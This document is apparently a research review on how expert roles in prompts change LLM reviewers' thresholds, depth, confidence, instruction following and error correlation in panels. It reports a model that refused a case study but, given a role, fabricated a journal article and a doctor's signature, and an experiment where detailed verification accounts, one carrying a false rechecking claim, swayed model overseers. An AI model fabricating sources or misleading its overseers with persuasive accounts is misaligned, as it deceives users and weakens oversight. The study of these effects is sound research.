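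A role is also an awkward way to set a threshold, because "cautious" and "bold" had no consistent effect and identity roles made Gemini flag less. A developer who knows how harmful misses and false alarms are can ask the model for a score and choose the cut-off directly, and a small set of labelled examples helps with that choice. Dong and colleagues pushed five models towards acting on each of five tests, and balanced accuracy fell in 12 of the 25 combinations of model and test. It fell in only one when they used fifty labelled examples from each test to choose the direction and size of the push.

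## How roles change depth, wording and confidence

When a model answers as an expert, people read much more than a yes-or-no verdict. The written answer may cover more ground, use more technical language or sound more certain, and any of these can make it seem that the model found more. Covering more ground could be a real improvement, but sounding more certain helps only if the answers are also right more often.

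### The same request with a role added

In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues used logs of real conversations in which people had given a model a role and then a task. They wrote two versions of each request that differed only in the role. One request asked for Python code to detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain and spinal cord injuries, and the second version added "as a data scientist". Eight models answered both versions of about 1,340 requests. Another model then played the user and asked follow-up questions. Only the first turn is a strict comparison, because the follow-up questions depended on the earlier answers.

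For each request, a model that wasn't shown the role wrote short checklists of yes-or-no questions, and Qwen3.5-397B judged both answers against them. The questions on "expert content depth" covered topics such as priorities, trade-offs and unusual cases. Each answer received a score from 1 to 5 based on the share of questions it passed. The team also added instructions to both versions, such as using no commas or writing exactly eight sentences, and an ordinary program checked whether the models followed them.

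| Model | Depth, no role | Depth, role | Instructions followed, no role | Instructions followed, role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.56 | 3.55 | 76.9% | 52.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.84 | 3.76 | 80.3% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 2.93 | 3.91 | 80.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.24 | 4.20 | 84.5% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.45 | 3.83 | 78.4% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.26 | 3.25 | 74.9% | 58.0% |
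| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.28 | 3.80 | 89.4% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.99 | 2.04 | 89.0% | 58.9% |

Ji and colleagues report depth gains of 19.8 points for Qwen3.5-4B and 7.7 for GPT-5.4. They divide the change in score by five, but the scale spans only four points, so these figures understate the gains in checklist questions passed. Qwen passed about 25 more questions in every hundred, and GPT-5.4 about 10 more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not change, and Llama's small gain could be due to chance. Lack of room to improve doesn't explain Claude's result, because Gemini started at almost the same depth and did improve.

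In the sepsis example, the plain answer described a generic prediction program. With the data scientist role, the answer also warned that giving a lot of fluid, the standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury because the brain may swell. The depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2. People hope an expert reviewer will add warnings like this, but this one comes from medicine, not data science. The role may just have prompted a more specific answer, and a rerun of the plain prompt might also have produced the warning.

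*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a set of characters built on one model. All of them answered checkable questions correctly, but some answers were more complete than others. The characters gave the same core advice, and each added different points to it.

### Longer answers and deeper ones

Answers with a role were longer, and a longer answer can pass more checklist questions by mentioning more things. Ji and colleagues controlled for this in the four Qwen models, where the role had lengthened answers most. When they kept only pairs of similar length (a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2), the average gain in depth fell from 0.97 to 0.46. A statistical adjustment for length reduced it to 0.36, or about 9 more questions passed in every hundred.

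The gain that remains after adjusting for length is the best evidence in the study that a role changes content. If the role had only padded the answers, answers of equal length should have scored the same with or without it. The model seems to have covered different things in a similar number of words. The adjusted figure may even be too low, because useful additions such as warnings also make an answer longer, and the adjustment removes some of their value along with the effect of padding.

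How much to trust the gain depends on the checklist and the judge. A checklist can show fairly well whether an answer mentions something, but an answer gets no credit for raising a real problem that the checklist's author didn't think of. Three people scored 100 pairs of answers without knowing which answers had a role, and they ranked them for depth much as the judge did (correlations of 0.84 to 0.89). But they used the same checklists, so their agreement doesn't show that the checklists measure expertise. Neither they nor the judge looked up whether the claims were true.

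The results also depend on which model judges the answers. Four models scored the same 200 pairs of answers from Qwen3.5-397B with the same checklists. The gain in depth was 0.35 with Qwen3.5-397B itself as judge, 0.37 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.28 with GPT-5.4 and only 0.05 with Claude Opus 4.8. Qwen's figure is well below the 0.96 it gave on the full set, a gap too large to be chance if the 200 pairs were a random sample. Qwen and Gemini rated answers with the role slightly more correct, while GPT and Claude rated them slightly less correct. All four rated answers with the role more complete as procedures or finished documents, by 0.49 to 0.63 points.

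A deeper review could report more real problems, more imaginary ones or both, so greater depth does not necessarily mean better detection.

### Invented details and ignored instructions

The study's closest equivalent to a false-alarm measure is a score for avoiding specific claims, such as statistics or citations, that nothing in the conversation supports. Ji and colleagues write in their abstract that roles increase such claims, but the changes are small. The largest was in Qwen3.5-4B, whose score fell from 4.63 to 4.51, or about three more failed questions in every hundred. Five of the eight models got significantly worse, two showed no clear change, and GPT-5.4 improved slightly. The decline in the Qwen models disappeared after the adjustment for length.

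Unsupported detail looked like a more serious problem when the judge compared answers directly. For the six models with such comparisons, the judge preferred the role answer on this measure only 22% to 36% of the time. A direct comparison records which answer is better, however small the difference, so a slight but common tendency can produce a lopsided result. The most plausible explanation is that role answers contain somewhat more unsupported detail because they contain more detail of every kind.

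In one case, a model refused to write a medical case study that called for images that did not exist. As a "medical researcher", it wrote the study and added a made-up journal article and the signature of a made-up doctor. The refusal scored 1.0 for depth and 5.0 for avoiding unsupported claims, the latter only because it claimed nothing. The study scored 5.0 for depth and 2.6 for avoiding unsupported claims.

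The loss in instruction following is much clearer. It ranged from 17 to 30 percentage points, occurred in all eight models and did not depend on a model's judgment. Adjusting for length hardly changed it. One user asked for a search pattern to find German mentions of a thirteenth month's salary and said the response should contain no commas. Without a role, the model returned only the pattern. As an "analyst", it added an introduction and notes that contained four commas.

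Models broke rules about keywords, length and closing phrases more often than rules about titles and section labels. A stray comma does no harm in most reviews, but software that reads a reviewer's output may depend on exact wording. Some prompts also use a rule to limit false alarms, such as telling the model to answer "no" if uncertain. The study did not test whether roles also weaken rules of this kind, but if they do, they could indirectly change the model's threshold for answering "yes".

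### More depth, less clarity

In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. It answered with no role, with a short role such as "You are an expert economist", and with one of 38 more detailed roles. Software chose the detailed role by comparing the question's text with the role descriptions, and in one version a second model picked the best from a shortlist. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them.

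| | Expertise depth | Clarity | Accuracy | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.05 | 4.39 |
| Short expert role | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.05 | 4.37 |
| Detailed role, chosen from a shortlist | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.01 | 4.38 |

Depth rose and clarity fell, and these changes offset each other in the average, which also includes relevance, safety and whether the information was current. The short role produced about two thirds of the gain in depth and half of the loss in clarity. The detailed role scored slightly better than no role on requests for advice (4.40 against 4.38) and worse on requests for an explanation (4.32 against 4.44). Extra cautions may help someone with chest pain, but someone who asks how interest rates affect inflation mostly needs a clear explanation.

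Role answers were again longer, with more caveats and specialist terms. The team did not control for length here, so some of the added depth could be professional language. Ji and colleagues found that models took on the style of a role more readily than its point of view. GPT-5.4 scored 91 out of 100 for suitable tone and vocabulary but 68 for reflecting the role's experience and priorities. The tone score is less certain because people agreed poorly with the judge about tone.

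### Confidence without accuracy

A model's stated confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers often measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

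Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total. Suppose a reviewer reports 100 possible defects, each with 80% confidence, and is right about 80 of them, so its ECE is zero. If an expert role raises its confidence to 90% and changes nothing else, the ECE becomes 10 points. A system that forwards only findings with confidence above 85% would have forwarded none of them before and would now forward them all, which has the same effect as lowering the system's threshold.

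In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested how roles affect confidence in Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Each model answered science questions in groups of ten as an expert, a layperson or a randomly chosen person. A separate prompt asked it to estimate how many of the ten answers would be right. The estimates were higher for experts and lower for laypeople, but accuracy stayed about the same. However, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) found in *Playing Pretend* that low-knowledge roles often reduce accuracy on harder tests.

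The wording of the second prompt weakens the result. It described someone called "A" as an expert in the subject and asked how many questions A could answer. It is reasonable to expect an expert to answer more questions than a layperson, but that expectation doesn't show how confident the model would be in its own answers while playing the expert.

Another experiment in the same study addressed the model as "you" but gave it a race, gender and age instead of a profession. Llama and Claude became underconfident in these roles, by an amount that varied with the identity, while their accuracy hardly changed. GPT-4o was nearly unaffected. A role can therefore change some models' stated confidence with little effect on their accuracy, but this is not direct evidence about expert roles.

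Other results on older models are mixed. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found almost no difference in stated confidence between "You are a confident GPT" and "You are a cautious GPT". *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* tested epilepsy diagnosis and found that confidence and performance both rose as the role became more specialised. With the role of "expert epileptologist", GPT-4's performance rose by 13.7% and its confidence by 9%, so the extra confidence may have been justified. Mixtral's performance rose by only 4.5%, but its confidence rose by 8%.

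Recent studies have measured confidence in newer models, but without expert roles. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 7 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that when models act as judges, the verdicts of newer commercial models match their stated confidence more closely than those of older ones. But *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that on an unusual task, identifying which answer a seventeen-year-old had written, stated confidence did not predict correctness in five of six leading models.

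Newer models' confidence in an answer still depends on how the prompt presents it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that six open models were up to 26% more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as a user's. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests why a model's stated confidence can fail to match its accuracy. The model's internal activity contains a fairly accurate signal of whether its answer is right, but that signal is almost unrelated to the one that governs the confidence it states. An expert role could plausibly affect one signal and not the other, though neither study tested this.

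### How an expert-looking answer affects an overseer

The form of an answer can influence the person or model that checks it. Clinicians in the triage study preferred the medical roles' safety advice, but that preference doesn't show that the advice leads to better decisions. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* measured how accurately physicians diagnosed radiology cases and found that the format of a model's advice had a large effect. Physicians given the model's standard answer were 5.0 percentage points more accurate than those without advice, but this gain could be chance (margin −1.8 to +11.8).

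In an experiment on restaurant recommendations, Chen and colleagues found that models acting as overseers raised more false alarms when a recommendation came with a careful account of how someone had checked it. The models still caught nearly every bad recommendation. The experiment used 19 requests, each with several requirements, such as a French restaurant in Nashville with a reasonable price, good food and good service. For every bad recommendation, the evidence included a customer review that exposed the problem.

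The recommendation came with one of four accounts of the checking:

- no account;
- a four-step summary;
- a longer walkthrough that declared each requirement satisfied;
- the same walkthrough with an added claim to have rechecked one requirement, which was false when the recommendation was bad.

The team generated the accounts from templates, so a longer account did not mean anyone had done more checking. In half of the trials, a label on each review also named the restaurant it described. The five models made 4,551 usable judgments. The table shows how often three of them rejected good recommendations.

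| Model | No labels, no account | No labels, longest account | Labels, no account | Labels, longest account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

Without labels, the other two models rose too little to establish an effect, Claude Opus 4.6 from 22% to 30% and Claude Opus 4.7 from 26% to 37%. With labels, both stayed about level. The effect therefore occurs in some model overseers but not in general. The experiment can't show what makes an overseer resistant, because it tested two models from one company and three from others.

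Labels cut the odds of rejecting a good recommendation to about a third. Without labels, the most common reason overseers gave for a wrong rejection, in about 60% of cases, was that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Labels eliminated that reason, but longer accounts still led the three models in the table to reject more good recommendations. In about half of the remaining wrong rejections, the overseer rejected the recommendation because one of the requirements wasn't confirmed in any review. A detailed account contains more claims, so an overseer has more chances to find one it can't confirm.

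False alarms rose most between the short summary and the detailed walkthrough, then levelled off even though the last account was the longest, so length alone doesn't explain the pattern.

The overseers' confidence was only sometimes a useful warning of error. Gemma's average confidence was 76% when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 91% when it rightly accepted one, so a confidence cut-off could remove some of its false alarms. Qwen's averages in the same two cases were 94% and 95%.

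Chen and colleagues calculate that, for 1,000 recommendations, half of them bad, a detailed account without labels would prevent 7 misses and cause 105 more false alarms. It would be worthwhile only if a miss were at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

An expert role could have a similar effect if it leads a model to describe its procedure at length, which the more complete procedures in Ji and colleagues' study suggest it might. Chen and colleagues did not vary the role of the model whose work the overseers checked. They also told every overseer that it was an independent quality-control reviewer and that the assistant was sometimes wrong, which may have made all of them more likely to reject work. A real expert answer, unlike a template, might contain evidence that helps an overseer confirm good work. The experiment does not settle the more worrying case, in which the evidence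 does not reveal a flaw and a convincing account might still lead an overseer to approve bad work.

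## What a role changes inside the model

A model can miss the permission problem in the billing function because its internal activity doesn't distinguish the function from a safe one. A role can then help only by changing how the model processes the code. If the activity does distinguish them but the model doesn't use that information in its answer, the role only has to change how the model reaches a verdict.

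Written reviews show only part of this gap, since some models name a defect and still approve the patch. But a model may also have information about a defect it doesn't mention, and finding that out requires access to its internal activity.

### Probes and patching

A language model processes a prompt in a stack of layers, often 30 or more. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, and these lists are the model's internal activity. The list for a token can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones. The model computes the first word of its answer from the list for the last token of the prompt.

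A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these numbers. To build one for code review, they would run a model on programs known to be flawed or sound, record the activity at one layer, and fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups. If the probe also works on new programs, the activity contains information about whether a program is flawed, but the model may not use that information in its answer.

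Activation patching tests whether a particular part of a model's internal activity affects its answer. Researchers run the model twice under different conditions, then copy part of the activity from the first run into the second at a chosen layer and token. If the second run's answer shifts towards the first's, the copied activity carries something the answer depends on.

### Information that never reaches the answer

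Laubrock used both methods in the study of AI-written German texts. The study covers six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, each before and after instruction training. For each text, Laubrock compared a probe with the model's own tendency to answer "human" or "AI".

| Texts | d′ of probes (median) | d′ of answers after instruction training (range over six models) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.81 to +0.28 |
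| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | −1.01 to +0.07 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | −0.49 to +0.68 |

The models' internal activity contained plenty of information about who wrote a text, but the models used little of it in their answers or used it the wrong way round. A classifier that only counted words did about as well as the probes, and a probe trained on newspaper segments tended to mistake AI chat messages for human ones and vice versa. The probes had found cues that mark AI writing in one kind of text, and the models had no evident way to determine which cues applied. The probes' results therefore don't show that the models recognised AI writing.

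The prompts that stated the share of AI texts mainly changed the threshold. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough for both measures to change freely, the threshold changed reliably every time and sensitivity only 3 times. Across all 72 comparisons, sensitivity changed reliably in 28, but in no consistent direction.

None of these prompts assigned an expert role, so the study can't show what a role does. Labelled examples improved sensitivity more than these prompts did. When Laubrock put 16 of them before each chat message, d′ rose reliably in 8 of 11 set-ups. But unlike a job title, such examples show a model which features go with which answer.

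The model Apertus judged the textbook summaries with a d′ of 0.43 before instruction training and −0.04 after the first stage of training. To help locate the gap, Laubrock used patching, which here meant copying activity from the earlier version into the later one, halfway up the layers. Copying the activity for the text gave a d′ of −0.11, while copying the activity for the question and answer cue that followed the text raised it to 0.41. So at that depth, training had changed how the model used the text to answer the question, not how it represented the text. In the lower layers, though, the activity for the text carried part of the difference.

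For negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", probes separated true from false perfectly in Apertus and in another model, OLMo 2, before any instruction training, although both models answered badly. Training corrected the answers. In OLMo 2, copying only the activity for the statement, at layer 12 of 32, transferred 82% of the improvement. Training had therefore changed the representation of the statement in a way that affected the answers, but the probe score could not reflect the change because it was already at its maximum. For the same reason, a study of expert roles would need patching as well as probes.

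### How a role reaches the answer

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, traced the effect of a role through three small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B. The models answered MMLU questions in roles that differed by a single word, such as "good student", "bad student" and "Asian student". For questions that a model got right in one role and wrong in another, Poonia and Jain copied activity from the successful run into the failed one, one component at a time. They measured how much this raised the score of the right option relative to the average for all four options.

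In Llama 3.2 1B, the components that mattered most were the parts of layers 1 to 3 that process each token separately and the attention parts of layers 9 to 11, which bring in information from other tokens. Copying the first layer's activity for the role word alone had nearly the same effect as copying it for the whole prompt. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early layers process the role word's meaning and the middle layers use the result to influence the answer. *Tracing the Persona Circuit*, a study of role-play, describes a broadly similar sequence in which a model gathers clues about a character, combines them into an intention and puts it into words.

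Poonia and Jain tested no expert roles, and the effect they traced was tiny. Roles with a negative adjective lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 0.27 percentage points compared with positive ones. If such a small shift changed the model's answer to a question, the options were probably almost tied. The experiment shows how information about the role travels through the model, but not whether that information changes what the model computes about the question or only which option it favours.

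Studies disagree about which layers matter, partly because they measure different things. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) found the clearest differences in the last third of the layers of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It measured how well each layer's activity separated statements that fit a persona from those that don't, using 14 sets of statements about personality, ethics and politics. In Llama 3 8B, the separation for agreeableness rose from 0.50 in an early layer to 0.79 in the last, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The models read sentences such as "Lively, adventurous, willing to take risks" without being assigned a role, so the results show where a model distinguishes kinds of statement. *PersonaManifold* (2026) did assign roles, about 2,000 of them, including a "conflict-averse pediatrician". It used layers between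 12 and 20, where earlier work had located most of the information about personas.

### Reviewers are close to the default assistant

Expert roles may have little effect on accuracy because they barely move the model from its usual state. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tested this indirectly by comparing 275 roles in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each role, Lu and colleagues generated 1,200 answers and averaged the model's activity over the answers that fit the role. They then looked for the directions along which these averages differed most. Their method resembles that of *Persona vectors* (Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others, 2025), which treats a character trait as a direction in the model's activity.

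The main direction was nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. The default assistant was 3% of the full range from the reviewers' end. Models given a role near that end, such as lawyer or debugger, typically still described themselves as an AI that could help with legal or technical matters.

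The role in "You are a code reviewer" thus seems close to what the model already does. That would fit the small effects on factual tests, but it can't explain the larger shifts in triage. Distance along one direction is also a crude measure, since two roles can be equally close to the assistant and still differ in ways that matter for a task. Lu and colleagues asked questions meant to bring out character, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. The model's internal activity might look different when it searches for SQL injection.

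### Plain facts and contested claims

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, come closest to testing whether a role changes what a model represents about an item. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B, with no role assigned, to separate true from false statements. They applied the same probes after telling the model to respond as a liberal Democrat or a conservative Republican.

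On uncontroversial facts, the probes were 94% to 99% accurate without a role and nearly as accurate with one, except for a probe that used only eight features of the model's activity. Its accuracy fell from 97% to 88% in the conservative role. Roles changed the probes' readings much more on contested political claims. For claims that liberals tend to endorse, one probe's median estimate of the probability that a claim was true was 86% with no role and 98% in the liberal role. In the conservative role, the median was well below 50% for all three types of probe.

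Kozlowski and colleagues probed the model at the last token of the prompt, where it is already preparing its answer. The probe could therefore be partly detecting what the model is about to say, so the results don't establish that a role changes what the model treats as true, even on questions where people disagree.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this problem in Gemma 3 27B. They told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it examples of reversed answers. A probe for factual answers then rated false answers as more factual than true ones. They retrained the probe to work correctly despite the opposite-day prompt, then replayed conversations in which a model plays a role, for example by claiming to be conscious. The probe's readings stayed roughly the same for basic science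 questions but reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation. The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the model's layers, as soon as the probe became reliable, so it is probably not just a last-minute change of wording. However, these conversations lasted several turns, and a one-line job title might have much less effect.

Evidence from models trained to play a character points more towards a change in what they say than in what they represent as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) studied models playing historical figures, mainly using Llama 3.3 70B. A model playing Darwin in 1882, for example, would assert that light travels through the "luminiferous aether", a substance that does not exist. After ordinary fine-tuning on such a character, the model made these claims, but a truth probe rated them as barely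 more true than before. When a user objected, the model largely withdrew the claim while staying in character. More intensive character training, however, shifted the probe readings in the larger model.

These results suggest that, in code review, a role may not change how the model represents something close to a plain fact, such as whether an attacker can inject a command into a given program. A role could have more influence on questions that are more a matter of opinion, such as whether the flaw is serious enough to block a release. This is a guess that needs its own experiment, because none of these studies tested code.

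### An experiment that would decide

A direct test would use a few hundred programs that contain a planted defect, each paired with a repaired version. An open model would judge every program three times, once with no role, once with an expert role and once with an unrelated role of the same length. Researchers would train probes to detect the defect and compare the probes' d′ with the d′ and threshold of the model's verdicts. The results in the table are invented, and the verdicts come from the earlier example of 200 files.

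| | d′ of probe on the code | d′ of verdicts | c of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 1.80 | 1.09 | +0.29 |
| Role changes how the model represents the code | 2.40 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Role helps the model use what it represents | 1.80 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Role only moves the threshold | 1.80 | 1.09 | −0.29 |

Another check is to place the role after the code. Activity for a token can't depend on later tokens, so a role placed there can't change the activity for the code. If it still improves verdicts just as much, it doesn't need to change how the model first processes the code. If it helps only when it comes before the code, patching could show whether the improvement comes from changes in the activity for the code.

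Planted defects can leave superficial traces, so the probes should be compared with a simple word-counting classifier, as in Laubrock's study. A probe trained on the model without a role may also work less well once the model has one. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that a model represents the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently depending on its role. But *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) found that a probe trained on the default assistant's choices between tasks also predicted the choices of other characters, including an evil one with roughly opposite preferences. Training separate probes with and without the role would show whether the role removes the information or only changes how the model represents it.

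Models that reason at length before answering are harder to test because they can find a defect while writing out their reasoning, which a probe on the code alone would miss. The experiment should begin with immediate one-word verdicts, then apply probes to the reasoning as well. Outside researchers can run it only on models whose weights are available, which excludes the leading commercial ones.

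None of these studies included the full experiment, and no other published test of it has turned up. Laubrock compared probes with verdicts but did not vary the role. Kozlowski and colleagues varied the role but did not test whether the model found defects.

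## Whether copies with different roles make different mistakes

A panel of several model calls helps only if some members are right where others are wrong. If three members are each correct on 80% of items and their errors are independent, a majority vote is correct on 89.6%. If they all err on the same items, the vote is correct on 80%, the same as a single member.

### What correlated votes are worth

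The error correlation φ measures how strongly two reviewers tend to err on the same items. Researchers score each item 1 if a reviewer gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right, then take the ordinary correlation between the two reviewers' scores. Suppose two reviewers each get 20 of 100 items wrong. If they share 4 errors, the number expected by chance, φ is 0. If they share 12, φ is 0.5, and if they share all 20, φ is 1.

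A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish converts φ into a number of independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies it to panels of language models:

independent votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

Averaging n unrelated votes divides the variance, a measure of random variation, by n. If every pair of votes has correlation φ, averaging divides the variance by only n / (1 + (n − 1)φ), which is the number of unrelated votes that would reduce it equally. Three votes with a φ of 0.86 are equivalent to about 1.1 unrelated votes, and three with a φ of 0.29 to about 1.9. This number can't exceed 1/φ, so even a hundred copies with a φ of 0.86 are equivalent to fewer than 1.2 unrelated votes.

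Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another. The correlation between two models' errors (φ) averaged 0.39, which makes nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time.

The formula assumes that every pair of members is equally correlated. Kohli also used a second method that doesn't need this assumption and got almost the same answer. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that the formula describes the variation in the raw error rate only if the members' errors vary equally, which for right-or-wrong verdicts means that the members have similar accuracy.

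The formula also doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*). Suppose three reviewers each get 20 of 100 items wrong and each pair shares 12 errors, so φ is 0.5 and the three votes are worth 1.5 independent ones. If all three share the same 12 errors, the majority is wrong about 12 items. If all three err together on only 4 items, and each pair errs together on a different 8, the majority is wrong about 28 items, more than any single reviewer.

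### A skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert

Yuelyu Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, measured φ between copies of one model in different roles. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat read the same claim and the same evidence and decided whether the evidence supported the claim. Each had a different role:

- The **skeptic** looked for contradictions, unsupported parts and missing evidence.
- The **advocate** defended the claim, accepting paraphrases and direct inferences as support.
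- The **domain expert** checked the names, quantities and relationships that matter in the field.

The copies first judged the claim separately. In a second round they read one another's arguments and could change their verdicts, a procedure researchers call debate. A fixed rule then combined the verdicts. Any two matching votes for or against the claim decided the outcome. Without such a majority, the skeptic's vote against the claim was enough to reject it, and otherwise the panel abstained.

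Ji used 1,950 examples from six datasets and ran each with all six speaking orders. The last column of the table shows the result of applying Kish's formula to the average of the three correlations.

| Dataset | φ, skeptic and advocate | φ, skeptic and expert | φ, advocate and expert | Three votes are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE (Wikipedia claims) | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 1.4 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 1.4 |
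| VitaminC (Wikipedia facts with small edits) | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| RAGTruth (answers based on retrieved documents) | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 1.3 |
| HaluEval (answers to questions) | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 1.1 |
| Composed (four WiCE claims joined together) | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.1 |

The advocate and the domain expert made largely the same mistakes on every dataset, although one was told to defend the claim and the other to audit it. The skeptic made clearly different mistakes on WiCE and SciFact, but the advocate and the expert usually agreed there, and their two votes settled the outcome before the skeptic's veto could apply. The correlations on the joined claims were very high because the copies shared one large error. The panel rejected 96% of the combinations that the evidence fully supported.

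Ji doesn't specify whether these correlations come from verdicts given before or after the copies read one another's arguments. If the verdicts came after, the discussion may have made them more alike.

The second round added little new content. Ji measured how much each second-round argument differed in meaning from everything in the first round, and the median was 0.07, where 0 means no difference. Confidence in the second round correlated closely with confidence in the first (0.69) but barely with being right (0.10). Reading the earlier discussion still raised accuracy on WiCE from 78.8% to 83.6%. The copies may have reconsidered evidence they already had.

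It is unclear whether the panel beat a single judge. Depending on the dataset, the panel's accuracy ranged from 4.4 points lower to 8.5 points higher, but the single judge was a different model, GPT-5 mini. When Ji replaced it with a reasoning model on three of the datasets, the panel went from leading by 8.5 points on VitaminC to trailing by 1.3. Ji says the study's largest limitation is that it didn't compare the panel with a single GPT-5.5 judge.

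### Can better role prompts fix the shared errors?

Poorly worded roles might explain the overlap, so Ji used an automatic method to rewrite the prompts based on the panel's failures, then tested the seven resulting alternatives on 120 new examples. The best one, a rewritten skeptic prompt, raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2%, and by 5.0 points on a second set of 120 examples. These gains are promising but uncertain. After a correction for testing seven alternatives, chance would produce a gain at least as large as the first about 11% of the time, and repeated runs of the original prompts differed by about 3.3 points.

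The gain on the first set consists of seven examples on which the panel had previously abstained. The new prompt required the skeptic to reject unsupported claims instead of abstaining. Because the scoring counted every abstention as an error, replacing one with a verdict could not lower the score. Ji describes this as a change of threshold. The skeptic had no new evidence, and there is no sign that it detected anything it had missed before.

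The rewritten skeptic's panel got 71 of the 120 examples right. The other 49 were wrong under the original prompts and all seven alternatives, so combining the versions would not have solved any more examples.

Ji attributes the persistent errors to the shared model, the shared evidence and the fixed voting rule. But 40 of the 49 errors were supported claims that the panel rejected, which is two thirds of the 60 supported claims in the set of 120. The panel may have rejected claims too readily, and none of the seven rewrites corrected this. These errors therefore don't prove that GPT-5.5 was unable to verify the claims.

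### A different threshold also lowers the correlation

Two copies can rank every item in the same order of suspicion and still have a low φ if their thresholds differ. The skeptic's low correlation with the advocate on WiCE therefore doesn't by itself show that it noticed different problems.

In the earlier example of 200 files, the model makes 60 errors with the plain prompt and 60 with the role that only lowers its threshold. The two versions share 40 of these errors, on 20 flawed files that both miss and 20 sound files that both flag. The φ between their errors is therefore 0.52, although the second version flags everything the first one flags and 40 more files. If the thresholds c were +0.45 and −0.45, φ would be about 0.29, the same as between the skeptic and the advocate on WiCE.

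Much of Ji's evidence suggests that the roles differ in their threshold for rejecting a claim. The prompts told the skeptic to look for grounds to reject and the advocate to look for grounds to accept. The panel tended to reject more claims when the skeptic spoke first and to accept more when the advocate did. But Ji doesn't report separate hit and false-alarm rates for each role, so the skeptic may also have found some problems that the advocate would have missed at any threshold.

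Counting the errors that only one copy catches would help to show whether roles change what the copies notice or only how readily they reject claims. If the skeptic is only quicker to reject claims than the advocate, the advocate should never reject a bad claim that the skeptic accepts, apart from chance variation between runs. If each copy caught errors that the other missed, and did so more often than reruns of a single prompt do, that would show that the roles had changed what the copies noticed.

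### Identical copies also make different mistakes

Reruns of the same prompt can also make different mistakes. Suppose a model is always right about 70 of 100 items, always wrong about 10, and right half the time on the other 20. Two reruns would each make about 20 errors and share about 15, for a φ of 0.69. A φ of 0.69 between a security researcher and a privacy lawyer would therefore not be evidence that their roles made them differ. Ji doesn't report φ for copies without roles, so the table can't show whether the roles lowered it.

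Other changes to the prompt also seem to do little to make copies' mistakes differ. Hossain and colleagues built ten judges by giving each of five open models two styles of prompt. On one dataset of paired answers, judges with different prompt styles shared errors as much as judges with the same style (difference in φ: 0.000 ± 0.014). *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data, calculates that 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 independent votes, and that a new prompt added little compared with a different family of models. Neither result concerns expert roles specifically.

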